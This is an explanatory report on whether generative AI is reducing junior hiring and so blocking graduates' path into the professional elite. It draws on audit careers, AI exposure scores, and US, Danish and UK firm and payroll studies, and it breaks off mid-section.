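# Whether AI is blocking graduates from the professional elite

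## How graduates reach the professional elite, and where AI could stop them

The professional elite are the people who hold senior, well-paid and influential posts in fields such as law, finance, consulting, accounting, technology, medicine and government. They include partners in large law firms and finance directors of listed companies. The group has no official definition, so any count of its members depends on the definition used.

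Most members of the professional elite took a degree, often did an internship, and then got an entry-level job, meaning one that requires little or no experience and from which employers promote people. For some years they did fairly routine work under supervision, which taught them the trade and showed the employer who was good at it. Then the firm promoted them, or they left and used their experience elsewhere.

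Generative AI, software that produces text, code and analysis on request, can now do a good deal of that routine work. Some forecasters infer that it will shut a generation of graduates out of the elite, and that their anger will destabilise politics. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI could push unemployment to 20%. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief by economists at Stanford University, cites his forecast as an example of AI leaders adding to public alarm. How plausible these predictions are depends on what junior staff do and what they gain from doing it.

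### Two years as an audit trainee

An external auditor examines another organisation's accounts and reports whether they are accurate. In the United States, people enter the job with a bachelor's degree in accounting or a similar subject, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*, the government's career guide to the occupation. Many students do an internship first. The licence that matters most for promotion in an audit firm is the Certified Public Accountant licence, which requires 150 semester hours of college coursework, 30 more than the usual degree, and a pass in a national exam.

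Audit trainees start with small tasks. In EY's *What sort of work can school leaver apprentices expect to be doing*, a page where the accounting firm's British staff answer applicants' questions, one trainee recalls spending the first few weeks drawing samples of financial transactions for the team to test. The team may then give the trainee a whole account, such as cash. In EY's *What does a typical day or week look like for an apprentice*, another trainee says that a senior and a manager review the work and leave comments, which the trainee has to deal with and learn from. *6 things every first year audit trainee should know*, by the recruitment firm Morgan McKinley, lists cash and the search for unrecorded liabilities (debts missing from the client's books) as typical first-year jobs, because they need little judgement.

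Trainees also meet the client. In a "walkthrough", the client's staff explain how a process such as paying suppliers works and what stops it from going wrong. EY's trainee took notes at these meetings in the first year and led them in the second. Stock counts follow the same pattern. Another EY employee shadowed a second-year colleague on the first count and later did one alone.

*Understanding the Expectations Gap in Auditing* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) describes a survey of 344 Dutch students and 161 junior auditors, in which the auditors found the work less repetitive and more intellectually demanding than the students expected. Even the routine checks matter. The Journal of Accountancy's *Tips for first year auditors* describes checks such as cash confirmations as critical to the integrity of the audit. Trainees also learn on the job, and *Learning the "Craft" of Auditing* (Westermann, Bedard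 and Earley, 2015) studies how auditors learn technical skills during paid client engagements. An hour of checking invoices therefore gives the client part of an audit, the trainee a lesson and the manager some evidence about the trainee. If software checks the invoices, the client still gets the audit, but the firm has to find another way to teach and assess its trainees.

After a few years the trainee becomes a senior. According to the Bureau, those who excel may then become managers or partners, open their own practice, or take an executive post at another company, and some become chief financial officers. The Bureau says public accountants often move into companies' own accounting departments, but movement the other way is less common. A graduate who doesn't start in public accounting therefore can't count on getting in later.

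### Few people get to the top anyway

The United States had about 1.58 million accounting jobs in 2024, but most accountants never get near a partnership. Their median pay was $81,680, and only the top tenth earned more than $141,420. Just 23% of accountants and auditors worked in accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll firms, where trainees start on the route to partner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives no figure for how many become partners.

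Few trainees can become partners because firms hire far more trainees than they have partnerships to fill. If a firm of stable size has ten partners who each serve for twenty years, one partnership falls vacant every two years. If it hires twenty trainees a year, forty people start for each vacancy, and thirty-nine of them leave or stop at a lower rank. Some of those who leave will reach the elite by another route, perhaps as a client's finance director.

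Now let the firm halve its intake. It still needs a new partner every two years, so it still makes one, and each trainee's chance of becoming that partner doubles to one in twenty. The number of people who reach the top hasn't changed. What has changed is how many got to try, and quite possibly which sort of people they were. (If the intake shrinks so far that no good candidates are left, the firm has a different problem, and so does everyone who hoped to hire its former staff.)

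For this reason, a general fall in graduate jobs is weak evidence that the route to the elite has closed. Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Country for Young Grads* that a bachelor's degree is no longer a reliable path to professional employment, and they count AI among the causes, along with leaner staffing and an oversupply of graduates. Their claim covers all graduates, most of whom would never have joined the elite. Graduate employment could fall while the leading firms hire as before, or a few hundred prestigious employers could stop training juniors with little effect on the national figures.

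### Which junior tasks AI can take over

Older office software followed rules that a programmer had written out. The large language models behind generative AI learn patterns from enormous quantities of text, and a user can ask them in ordinary language for a summary, a contract clause or a piece of code. Newer systems, which their makers call agents, can open files, run a calculation, check the result and write it up unattended. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) notes that the company's model, Claude, can now work this way for hours. When people use Claude's chat and desktop tools for work, the most common product is a document or report (20% of conversations), followed by explanations, draft emails, and analyses and summaries.

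That list closely resembles a junior professional's week. The SIEPR economists also observe that junior roles often consist of routine research, analysis and writing, most of which AI can now do. In an audit, the tasks AI could most obviously take over are drawing samples, matching invoices to ledger entries, comparing a balance with the bank's confirmation and writing up the notes of a walkthrough. Counting stock in a warehouse is less exposed to language models. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) names PwC and Deloitte among the large firms adopting AI agents to analyse financial statements.

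Economists often explain why AI might hurt juniors more than seniors by distinguishing codified from tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach in courses, such as the accounting rule for a lease. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to write down, such as the sense that a client's explanation is a little too smooth. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but hardly any tacit knowledge. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) raise the possibility that AI substitutes for codified knowledge, the core of formal education, while making experienced people's tacit knowledge more productive.

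Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users gives the idea some support. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. Respondents mostly named judgement, context and reading a situation as things AI would never manage. The gap is modest, and these are the opinions of keen users. Veterans and beginners also expected about the same amount of further progress from AI over the next year, so the advantage of experience may be temporary.

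The distinction matters for careers because people acquire tacit knowledge by doing work that mostly requires codified knowledge. For example, people learn to spot a bad invoice only after looking at many good ones.

### How researchers measure exposure

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Nearly every study of AI and jobs relies on some version of it, and the most widely used version comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks, 19,265 of them in the edition they used. Human raters and the model GPT-4 then sorted the work into three groups:

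- Direct exposure: a chatbot alone could cut the time the task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about.
- Exposure with tools: a chatbot alone could not do that, but software built on top of it could.
- No exposure: neither would save that much time, or the quality would drop.

Each occupation then gets three scores. α counts only tasks that are directly exposed. β, the score most later studies use, also counts tasks exposed with tools, at half weight. ζ counts both kinds in full. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which three are directly exposed, four are exposed with tools and three are not exposed, its α is 30%, its β 50% and its ζ 70%.

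Based on human ratings, occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree had an average AI exposure (β) of 47%, compared with 6% for those that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing.

The exposure scores describe the AI of early 2023, as Lund, Euyang and colleagues point out in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), and later studies that use them don't always repeat the original cautions. Updating the scores isn't simple. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which three newer models applied the same rubric, and the average exposure they assigned differed 3.6-fold. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work, which is roughly where tacit knowledge matters most. Eloundou and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that a list of tasks may leave out skills that competent work tacitly requires. For graduates, a major weakness is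 that each occupation gets a single score, so a first-year trainee and a partner with thirty years' experience are rated the same.

A second approach looks at how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches anonymised conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and classifies them as automation, where the user hands over the task with little further input, or augmentation, where the user and the model work on it together. *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (Axios, 2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of automation and "let's write this report together" as an example of augmentation. On Claude's website, 52% of use was augmentation. Automation is much more common among businesses that connect their own software to the model, and Anthropic put it at 77% of their use in September 2025.

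Anthropic's March 2026 study *Labor market impacts* combines the two approaches. It counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work, and it gives automated use full weight and assisted use half. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed use covered 33%. Legal restrictions, missing software, the need for a human to check the result and the limits of the models help to explain the difference.

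Usage records are also limited because they cover only one company's customers. A more serious problem is that "automation" in these records describes how someone used AI in a conversation, not whether an employer cut jobs. The person who types "translate this into French" may well be the junior employee whose job is supposedly at risk, using AI to finish work sooner.

### Why an exposed job is not a lost job

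GPT-4 rated accountants and auditors 100% exposed on the broad score, which means that AI with suitable software could halve the time each of their tasks takes. But GPT-4 gave this rating to 86 occupations, while human raters gave it to 15. Eloundou and colleagues also warn that a high score doesn't mean AI could fully automate the tasks.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, faster than employment as a whole. This projection takes AI into account. The bureau expects software to take over routine work such as data entry, leaving accountants more time for analysis and advice. But it projects a 6% fall in the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks between 2025 and 2035.

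Human accountability helps protect auditors. Hinks (2026) reported in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* that Britain's audit regulator has told firms that people remain accountable for the quality of an audit when AI does part of it. The mix of tasks in auditors' work also helps protect them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, a 2025 study by Menaka Hampole and colleagues, models a firm in which high average exposure to AI lowers demand for an occupation, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks offsets some of the loss because workers shift their effort to the other tasks.

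None of this guarantees trainees a place. Anthropic's researchers note that the Bureau's forecasts have added little predictive value beyond extending past trends in a straight line. The 5% growth figure also covers the whole occupation, so it could still hold if the profession kept its experienced people busy and hired fewer beginners each year.

### The claim as a chain of five links

The forecast that AI will block graduates from the elite, with political consequences, bundles together several claims:

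1. Employers offer fewer of the junior jobs that lead to senior posts.
2. AI is the reason, as opposed to interest rates, overhiring during the pandemic or a surplus of graduates.
3. The junior jobs that remain go disproportionately to people with the right university, family or contacts.
4. Those who miss out suffer for it years later, because they never got the training.
5. Enough of them turn their disappointment into political action to change how a country is governed. Peter Turchin's theory of elite overproduction, in which too many people compete for too few elite positions, is the best-known version.

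Each of these can be true or false independently of the others. If high interest rates explained the whole drop in junior hiring, AI would not be the cause, but graduates would still lack jobs and training and might still be angry. Access could become more unequal without any fall in the number of posts if employers changed how they choose candidates. Firms could also hire fewer graduates and do little lasting harm if people could learn the work elsewhere.

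The evidence on early jobs and on later careers also comes from different sources. Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI is falling, but they caution that their figures do not establish AI as the cause. Effects on later careers will take longer to appear. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a graduate who missed a trainee place that winter would not have been in line for a partnership until well into the 2030s. For now, researchers who want to know how a missed start affects later careers have to study people who left university during earlier hiring freezes.

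## How generative AI can cut junior hiring inside firms

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant made customer-support staff about 14% more productive on average and helped novices most. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, people with ChatGPT finished tasks faster and did them better, and weaker workers benefited most. An employer might reasonably conclude from these results that juniors now offer better value for their pay.

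Firms that adopt AI seem to hire fewer junior workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used online résumés to follow American firms before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell behind junior employment at other firms, while senior employment kept growing. They use "seniority-biased technological change" to mean technology that lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones.

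The experiments can't show how many juniors a firm will want, because they measure only how well people do a given task with and without AI. A firm can also give the task to the software or to someone else, and it decides each year how many people to hire. Hosseini and Lichtinger built a simple model of those choices in a paper last revised in May 2026.

### Three effects on junior hours

Picture all the tasks in a firm in a row, from the simplest to the most complex. Seniors' advantage over juniors grows along the row, so the firm saves money by giving juniors everything up to a certain point and seniors the rest. In an audit, the point might lie somewhere between testing a sample of invoices and judging whether a client's forecast is believable. AI then takes over a stretch at the simple end, where it costs less than a junior, and makes people faster at what remains. The demand for junior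 labour changes in three ways:

- Displacement: juniors lose the tasks that AI takes over, which always lowers demand for them.
- Productivity: juniors get through their remaining tasks faster, so the firm usually needs fewer hours for those tasks.
- Reallocation: if AI helps juniors more than seniors, juniors take on some work that seniors used to do, which raises demand for them.

In a hypothetical firm, juniors work a total of 100 hours a week. AI takes over tasks that used to fill 40 of those hours. It also helps juniors produce 20% more per hour on the remaining work, which now takes them 50 hours instead of 60. With AI's help they can also handle some of the easier senior work, and the firm passes 10 hours of it down to them. The total is now 100 − 40 − 10 + 10 = 60 hours. Every junior is more productive than before, as in the experiments, but the firm needs 40% less junior time.

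The second step assumes that the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions. That is roughly true of an audit, since being able to check bank balances faster doesn't mean more of them need checking. Other kinds of work are more flexible. In the model, the hours spent on a task that juniors keep change by the factor ρ(1 + δ)^(σ − 1). Here δ is the gain in juniors' productivity (0.2 in the example), σ measures how easily the firm can use more of one task and less of another, and ρ, which is never above 1, reflects the fall in the firm's overall costs. When σ is close to zero, the factor is about 1/1.2, which turns 60 hours into about 50. When σ is 1, only the fall in costs matters, so if AI makes the firm's output 10% cheaper to produce, 60 hours become 54. Hours on these tasks can rise only if σ is above 1, meaning that the firm can switch to using a lot more of the tasks that have become cheaper.

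Reallocation is therefore the main hope for juniors. It depends on how much more AI helps juniors than seniors, since no work moves down if it helps both equally. It also depends on how sharply seniors' advantage rises near the dividing point. A modest boost from AI will let juniors do the next task up if it is only a little harder, but a much larger boost may not be enough if that task is advising a client whether to sign.

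Seniors lose no tasks to AI in this model, though they may lose a few to juniors. The model doesn't explain why senior employment would grow, and if anything it implies a small fall, because seniors also get faster. Hosseini and Lichtinger say the growth they observe could come from changes in output or wages, which the model holds fixed.

### When growth could make up the loss

The hypothetical firm's output would have to grow by two thirds to bring junior hours from 60 back to 100, assuming the extra work needs the same mix of people and software.

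Whether customers would buy that much more depends on how strongly they respond to lower prices, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. In *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, gives the example of a freelance researcher who sells ten reports a year at $10,000 each. AI halves the time a report takes, and competition halves the price. If clients then buy more than twice as many reports, there is more work for researchers than before. His historical example is the car industry, where assembly lines made cars so much cheaper that employment in car making rose. He also says economists know little about which jobs today have demand that responsive to price.

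Lower prices are less likely to protect junior professionals' work than the freelancer's, because the freelancer's time is the whole cost of the product. Suppose junior pay makes up 30% of a firm's costs. Cutting junior hours by 40% would then save 12%. Even if the firm passed all of that on to clients, it would need 67% more business to restore the lost junior hours. Savings on seniors' time would allow a larger price cut, but the cost of the AI would offset some of it.

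Demand has more room to grow for some services than for others. A listed company needs one audit a year, however cheap audits become. In software, Klein Teeselink expects an enormous increase in the amount of code people produce. But he expects the resulting work to be checking that code, which takes expertise a new graduate may not have. He no longer writes code himself and says he may not need a research assistant to write it for him.

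### What happened at American firms

Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the model's main prediction on the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at 281,111 US firms between 2015 and early 2025. The data company Revelio Labs supplied the profiles and sorted each job into one of seven seniority levels, the lowest two of which count as junior.

No database lists which firms use generative AI, so Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build the technology into the firm's work. To find these adverts, they searched almost 199 million job adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", then used a language model to pick out 131,845 integrator adverts from about 603,000 matches. This identified 10,433 adopters, which made up under 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs. Before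 2023, about 30 firms a month advertised for their first integrator, and in August 2023, 456 did.

They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Junior employment at adopters and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to the end of 2022. The absence of a pre-trend (a difference between the groups that was already developing before the event) makes it more plausible that the two would have stayed parallel without AI. The two diverged from the first quarter of 2023. Six quarters after the split began, junior employment at adopters was about 9% lower than if it had kept pace with other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

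Adopters are unusual firms, however. They average 546 employees, against 108 at other firms, and more than half are in information or professional services, industries that could have cut juniors for other reasons. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also compared juniors with seniors inside each firm, to remove the effect of anything that hit the whole staff, and allowed for changes that affected juniors across an industry. The fall was again about 9%.

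They next split jobs by AI exposure, using the scores by Eloundou and colleagues described earlier. At adopters, junior employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed between late 2022 and early 2025, while senior employment in the same exposed occupations kept rising. This supports the model, because AI should affect juniors most where it can do most of their work. But junior employment in the exposed occupations had grown unusually fast at adopters between 2018 and 2022, and the later fall reversed only about half of that relative gain. Part of the fall could therefore be a correction after a boom.

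Most of the fall came from slower hiring. After the start of 2023, adopters hired about 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison implies they otherwise would have, and 1.1 fewer juniors left, whether by choice or through dismissal. Adopters cut junior hiring relative to other firms in all seven sectors that Hosseini and Lichtinger examined. Junior employment fell most steeply among people from mid-ranking universities.

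The paper describes the drop in junior hiring as about 80%, which seems too high. That percentage uses an earlier average of 5.06 junior hires a quarter, which looks like the average for all firms, most of them much smaller than the adopters. The paper's descriptive figures show adopters hiring about 30 people a quarter, half of them junior, so four fewer junior hires is closer to a 25% drop. The smaller figure also fits the other results better, since a net loss of three juniors a quarter at a firm with roughly 220 adds up to about 8% in six quarters.

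### Which tasks disappeared from job adverts

Employment figures can't show whether junior jobs disappeared because AI took over their tasks. To investigate this, Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match 355,013 job adverts from 1,000 firms to the standard tasks in the O*NET database. They then compared the tasks that firms asked for before and after the launch of ChatGPT.

If AI is displacing juniors, adopters should be asking them to do less of what AI does well. Their adverts show this to a modest extent. For each standard step up in a task's exposure to AI, its share of junior adverts fell by about four percentage points more at adopters than at other firms. Between the least and the most exposed tasks, the difference was 15 to 17 points. Exposed tasks didn't decline in the same way in senior adverts. The junior result is only just distinguishable from chance in the analysis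 of junior adverts alone, and somewhat firmer in the analysis that combines junior and senior adverts.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested for reallocation by checking whether tasks that had mostly appeared in senior adverts before 2023 started to appear in junior ones. They found no sign of this, but their estimates are imprecise, and they could have missed a shift about as large as the displacement they found. Firms may also give juniors harder work without rewriting the advert. The evidence on reallocation, the one effect that favours juniors, is therefore weak either way.

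A third check used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. In occupations staffed mostly by juniors, 52% of the classified use counted as automation, compared with 40% in occupations staffed mostly by seniors. The figures are grouped by occupation, so the users could have been of any rank.

### How far the American results apply to the professions

Identifying AI adopters by their adverts for integrators misses firms that buy ready-made tools, retrain their own staff or simply let people use chatbots. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this silent adoption and argue that it makes their estimates too small, because some firms in the comparison group are using AI too. The method can also wrongly count firms as adopters, since some adverts came from firms that install AI for customers, and a firm may advertise for an integrator but never hire one.

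A broader definition also counts a firm as an adopter if one of its workers describes doing AI integration work on their profile. This raised the number of adopters to 38,441, and the fall in junior relative to senior employment stayed about the same size. There is also some evidence that the narrow definition identifies firms that use AI. After ChatGPT's release, workers at those firms became much more likely to mention AI in their job descriptions, while the rise at other firms was small.

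The definition of a junior is a harder problem for the question of elite careers. It covers interns and trainees, but also assistants, technicians and shop staff, and the average junior in the data had started their first job roughly nine to twelve years earlier. But some graduates starting professional careers may count as senior. When Hosseini and Lichtinger told a language model how to sort adverts on the same seven-level scale, they gave "attorney" as an example of a senior role, so a law firm could stop recruiting new lawyers without any effect on its junior numbers.

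The main sample also leaves out about 800 of the largest employers, to stop a few of them from dominating the results. This matters because many prestigious graduate recruiters are very large. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a fall of similar size when they put these employers back in, but they had to assume that all of them were adopters, because sorting so many adverts would have taken too much computing.

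They tried to rule out other causes. Total job adverts fell at adopters from early 2023, which suggests that firms wanted fewer people, not that they lacked applicants, although the advert data don't separate junior from senior posts. They also found that adopters hadn't cut staff more than other firms after surprise changes in US interest rates between 2015 and 2021. But rates rose more steeply in 2022 and 2023 than at any time in those years, so this test is only partly reassuring. Comparing firms within the same industry accounts for part of the slump in technology hiring, but it can't account for any slump that hit the keenest AI users harder than their rivals.

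### Hiring freezes in expectation of AI

Junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI began to fall in the quarter after ChatGPT's launch. That is surprisingly fast, because firms normally take years to reorganise work around a new technology, and the chatbots of early 2023 couldn't do a trainee's job unaided.

Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were acting on what they expected AI to do. In their second model, which has two periods, a firm considering a hire weighs what the person will produce against the wage and the cost of recruitment. If the firm expects AI to do the job next year, it also counts the cost of letting the person go. The value of the work then has to cover w + c + βφ, where w is the wage, c is the cost of hiring, φ is the cost of dismissal, and β discounts that future cost.

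As an invented example, suppose the wage is $60,000, recruitment costs $5,000, dismissal costs $20,000 and β is 0.95. Without the prospect of automation, a trainee whose first year of work is worth $70,000 is worth hiring, because the threshold is $65,000. With the prospect of automation, the threshold rises to $84,000 and the firm leaves the post empty, even though the trainee's work that year is worth the same.

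This reasoning applies best where dismissing people is expensive. An audit firm loses many trainees every year anyway, so it could hire as usual and shrink later by not replacing those who leave. It would still have a reason to hire fewer trainees, because training costs money early on and the firm earns it back once the person is good at the job. If managers doubt that the job will exist in three years, they have less reason to pay for the training.

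Some circumstantial evidence supports the idea of early hiring freezes. Firms have mostly cut junior staff by not hiring, as the model predicts. References to AI in American companies' earnings calls tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. In May 2023, IBM's chief executive said the company expected to pause hiring for some roles because AI could replace about 7,800 jobs in the coming years. Hosseini and Lichtinger collected other examples, but say they can't test the idea directly. Public statements like these are weak evidence, because a company that wants to cut costs may cite AI to make itself look better.

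One of Hosseini and Lichtinger's results fits badly with the idea that firms froze junior hiring before advertising for AI integrators. Their main comparison counts a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised for an integrator in 2025. The gap in junior employment opens at the start of 2023, when only a few hundred of the 10,433 adopters had advertised. Early freezes would explain that, but then firms that advertised late should have been falling behind on juniors well before they advertised. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead measured from each firm's first integrator advert, junior employment was flat for the two years beforehand. It began to fall about two quarters after the advert and was 8% lower after eight quarters. The dates are rough, since a firm may use AI long before it advertises, but it isn't obvious how both results can be right.

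If firms froze junior hiring because of what they expected AI to do, the loss of jobs could be temporary. Firms that overestimated AI would find they still needed people to do the work and start recruiting again. Hosseini and Lichtinger raise this possibility. Their data end in March 2025, and AI can do considerably more now, so a firm that froze hiring in 2023 has less reason today to think it misjudged the technology. It may still have misjudged its need for people who can check the results. A later recovery in hiring would also do little for graduates who applied during the freeze, unless employers were willing to hire them late.

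### Danish workplaces that encourage AI

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reached a different result in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including accountants, legal professionals, financial advisers and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest survey, in late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of everyone's monthly pay, hours and employer through December 2024. The records also cover colleagues who didn't take part and people who had since left.

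About 43% of the workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, and 6% said it banned chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with the rest, before and after November 2022. Total hours in the encouraging workplaces had changed by no more than 2% relative to the others, and the share of early-career workers by no more than a third of a percentage point. Hiring and departures looked the same in both groups. The results held in workplaces that had also bought a company chatbot and trained people to use it, where 93% of workers had used a chatbot on the job and 28% did so every day. There was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

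Early-career employment did fall in Denmark in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, marketing and law. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated how much of this fall workplaces that encourage AI use could have caused. These make up 43% of workplaces, and the estimates allow for a fall of at most a third of a percentage point in the early-career share at each. That would lower the national share by 0.14 points, but it fell by about 0.6 points, from about 8%. By that calculation, adoption explains less than a quarter of the fall and possibly none of it.

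The work itself changed. Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and many had taken on new ones, such as checking AI output or writing the firm's rules for using it. Humlum and Vestergaard think employers adapted to the technology by changing what people did instead of how many people they employed. In the invented example, AI would have taken over some of the juniors' hours and the firm would have given them other work.

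They also found that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, mainly IT support and to some extent office work. This is a little like reallocation, with AI helping people do jobs they had less experience in. But they found no such movement into occupations that require years of prior education, such as accountancy and teaching, so the finding offers little encouragement to graduates hoping to enter a profession without following the usual route.

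### British and American firms with exposed jobs

Klein Teeselink studied Britain using millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025, according to King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025). He averaged occupations' AI exposure scores across each firm's staff, then compared firms with many exposed jobs to firms with few. He didn't try to find out which firms had adopted AI.

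The two groups behaved much alike until ChatGPT came out. Afterwards, he told Singh, the more exposed firms gradually hired fewer new people, paid less and employed fewer juniors. The declines were concentrated in high-wage firms and occupations, while exposure made little difference in low-wage industries. This finding is more relevant to the professional elite than most results, because graduates look for careers in the well-paid industries.

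Even so, Klein Teeselink doesn't claim to have shown that AI replaced anyone. He thinks uncertainty could explain the whole slowdown, with employers holding off on hiring because they don't know whether they will need the new staff in a few years. Hosseini and Lichtinger's explanation is similar, except that in theirs firms expect automation rather than being unsure about it.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, used a similar design for the United States. They scored firms' exposure to AI by the jobs they had in October 2022 and compared the most exposed four fifths with the least exposed fifth. Starting pay at the exposed firms fell by 6.3% for juniors and 5.9% for mid-level recruits relative to the other firms, while senior pay held steady or rose. In 2024 the share of new positions that were junior fell by 4%, and the mid-level share rose by about as much.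 A shortage of juniors should have raised their pay, so the fall in both their pay and their share of new positions suggests weaker demand for them.

The wage figures need some caution. Azar and colleagues also relied on Revelio Labs, which uses a predictive model to estimate missing salaries. The juniors that exposed firms hired in 2024 may differ from those they hired in 2021. Azar and colleagues found that exposed firms were recruiting juniors with less education than before, which could account for some of the lower pay.

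### Why the results differ

Location probably isn't the main reason the studies disagree about which firms were responsible for the fall in early-career jobs. Denmark had the same kind of fall, and Danish workers have taken up AI about as quickly as Americans. Humlum and Vestergaard also point out that Danish employers, like American ones, can hire and fire at low cost.

The Danish and American studies could both be right, because "adopting AI" can mean different things. Telling staff to use a chatbot costs a Danish employer almost nothing and leaves each person's job largely intact. An American firm that hires an integrator is paying to have its procedures rebuilt, which is likely to eliminate whole tasks. Chatbots might therefore help existing juniors, as in the experiments, while deeper changes reduce the number of juniors a firm wants.

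But the American firms also chose whether to adopt AI, and the adopters differ from other firms in size, industry and the kinds of people they employ. The Danish comparison is fairer, because once Humlum and Vestergaard accounted for occupation, firms' size, age and other recorded characteristics explained almost none of the variation in whether they encouraged chatbots. A critic could reasonably say that Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters were ambitious, technology-heavy firms that were moving towards more senior staff anyway, as the long rise in their senior employment suggests. The best evidence against this is that junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel before 2023.

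Hiring freezes make the comparison harder still. If every Danish law firm, with or without chatbots, took on fewer trainees because its partners expected AI to improve, early-career jobs would shrink across the profession, but a comparison of firms that had adopted chatbots with firms that hadn't would find no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such freezes would push their estimates towards zero, and name them, alongside the state of the economy, as a possible cause of the national fall. Their limit of a quarter covers only the effect of a firm's own adoption. They argue that firms without AI were hardly affected, partly because almost all of their workers reported no effect on their pay. But everyone who answered the survey had a job, and would have had no reason to notice that their employer hadn't hired a trainee.

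Comparing firms by their exposure to AI, as Klein Teeselink and Azar and colleagues do, avoids this problem, because a firm with many exposed jobs counts as affected whether it has adopted AI or is only waiting for it. But the comparison also includes the effects of anything else that hit office work after 2022, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

The studies also use different data. Humlum and Vestergaard have official records of who worked where, while the other three studies depend on profiles that people write and update themselves. Professionals and managers are overrepresented on LinkedIn, and Hosseini and Lichtinger checked that this imbalance hadn't changed between 2021 and 2025. Because the three studies share this kind of data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All four studies stop in 2025 or earlier, so they mostly cover a period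 when people used AI by asking it questions.

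## What payroll records show about young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records are less prone to error than the online profiles used in most of the firm studies, because employers rely on them to pay people. New records also arrive every month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have used them to track young American workers since August 2025, and the August 2026 revision of their paper includes data through June 2026.

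*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* compares occupations instead of firms. If AI replaces junior work, young people's employment should grow more slowly in jobs highly exposed to AI than in other jobs, while experienced people in the exposed jobs should be largely unaffected. The title refers to the birds that miners took underground because gas would harm them first.

### The ADP payroll data

ADP is the largest payroll company in the United States, and its clients employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only the firms that had records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Using a fixed set of firms prevents new ADP clients from being counted as new hiring. But it also excludes firms that closed or changed payroll provider, and the remaining firms look healthier than the economy as a whole. Employment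 in the sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the national rate.

The sample leans towards larger employers and has very few firms with fewer than ten staff. It also over-represents manufacturing and wholesaling and under-represents shops and restaurants. ADP anonymises the firms, so the researchers can't tell which of them use AI, or whether the sample includes the leading law firms, banks and auditors.

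ADP sorts more than 7,000 job titles into standard occupations. About 30% of the records have no title, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill in missing titles, where they can, with the same person's title from an earlier or later month. They say this choice doesn't drive their findings. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell either way, but by 12% with the missing titles filled in and by 8% without.

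To measure exposure, the study ranks occupations by the β score of Eloundou and colleagues and divides them into five groups. The most exposed group includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers, receptionists and paralegals. The second includes lawyers, financial analysts, management analysts, sales managers and family doctors. Nurses and schoolteachers are in the middle group, and cleaners, dishwashers and plumbers are at the bottom. "Exposed jobs" below means the top two groups, and "less exposed jobs" means the other three.

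### A 19% gap at ages 22 to 25

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employment in the most exposed group of occupations rose by about 4%, which could be a mild slowdown.

Among people aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment in exposed jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in less exposed jobs grew by about 10%. If exposed jobs had grown at the same rate, there would have been 110 young people in them for every 100 in November 2022. There were 89, which is 19% fewer, and this shortfall is called the kept-pace gap.

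Even so, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in the less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss:

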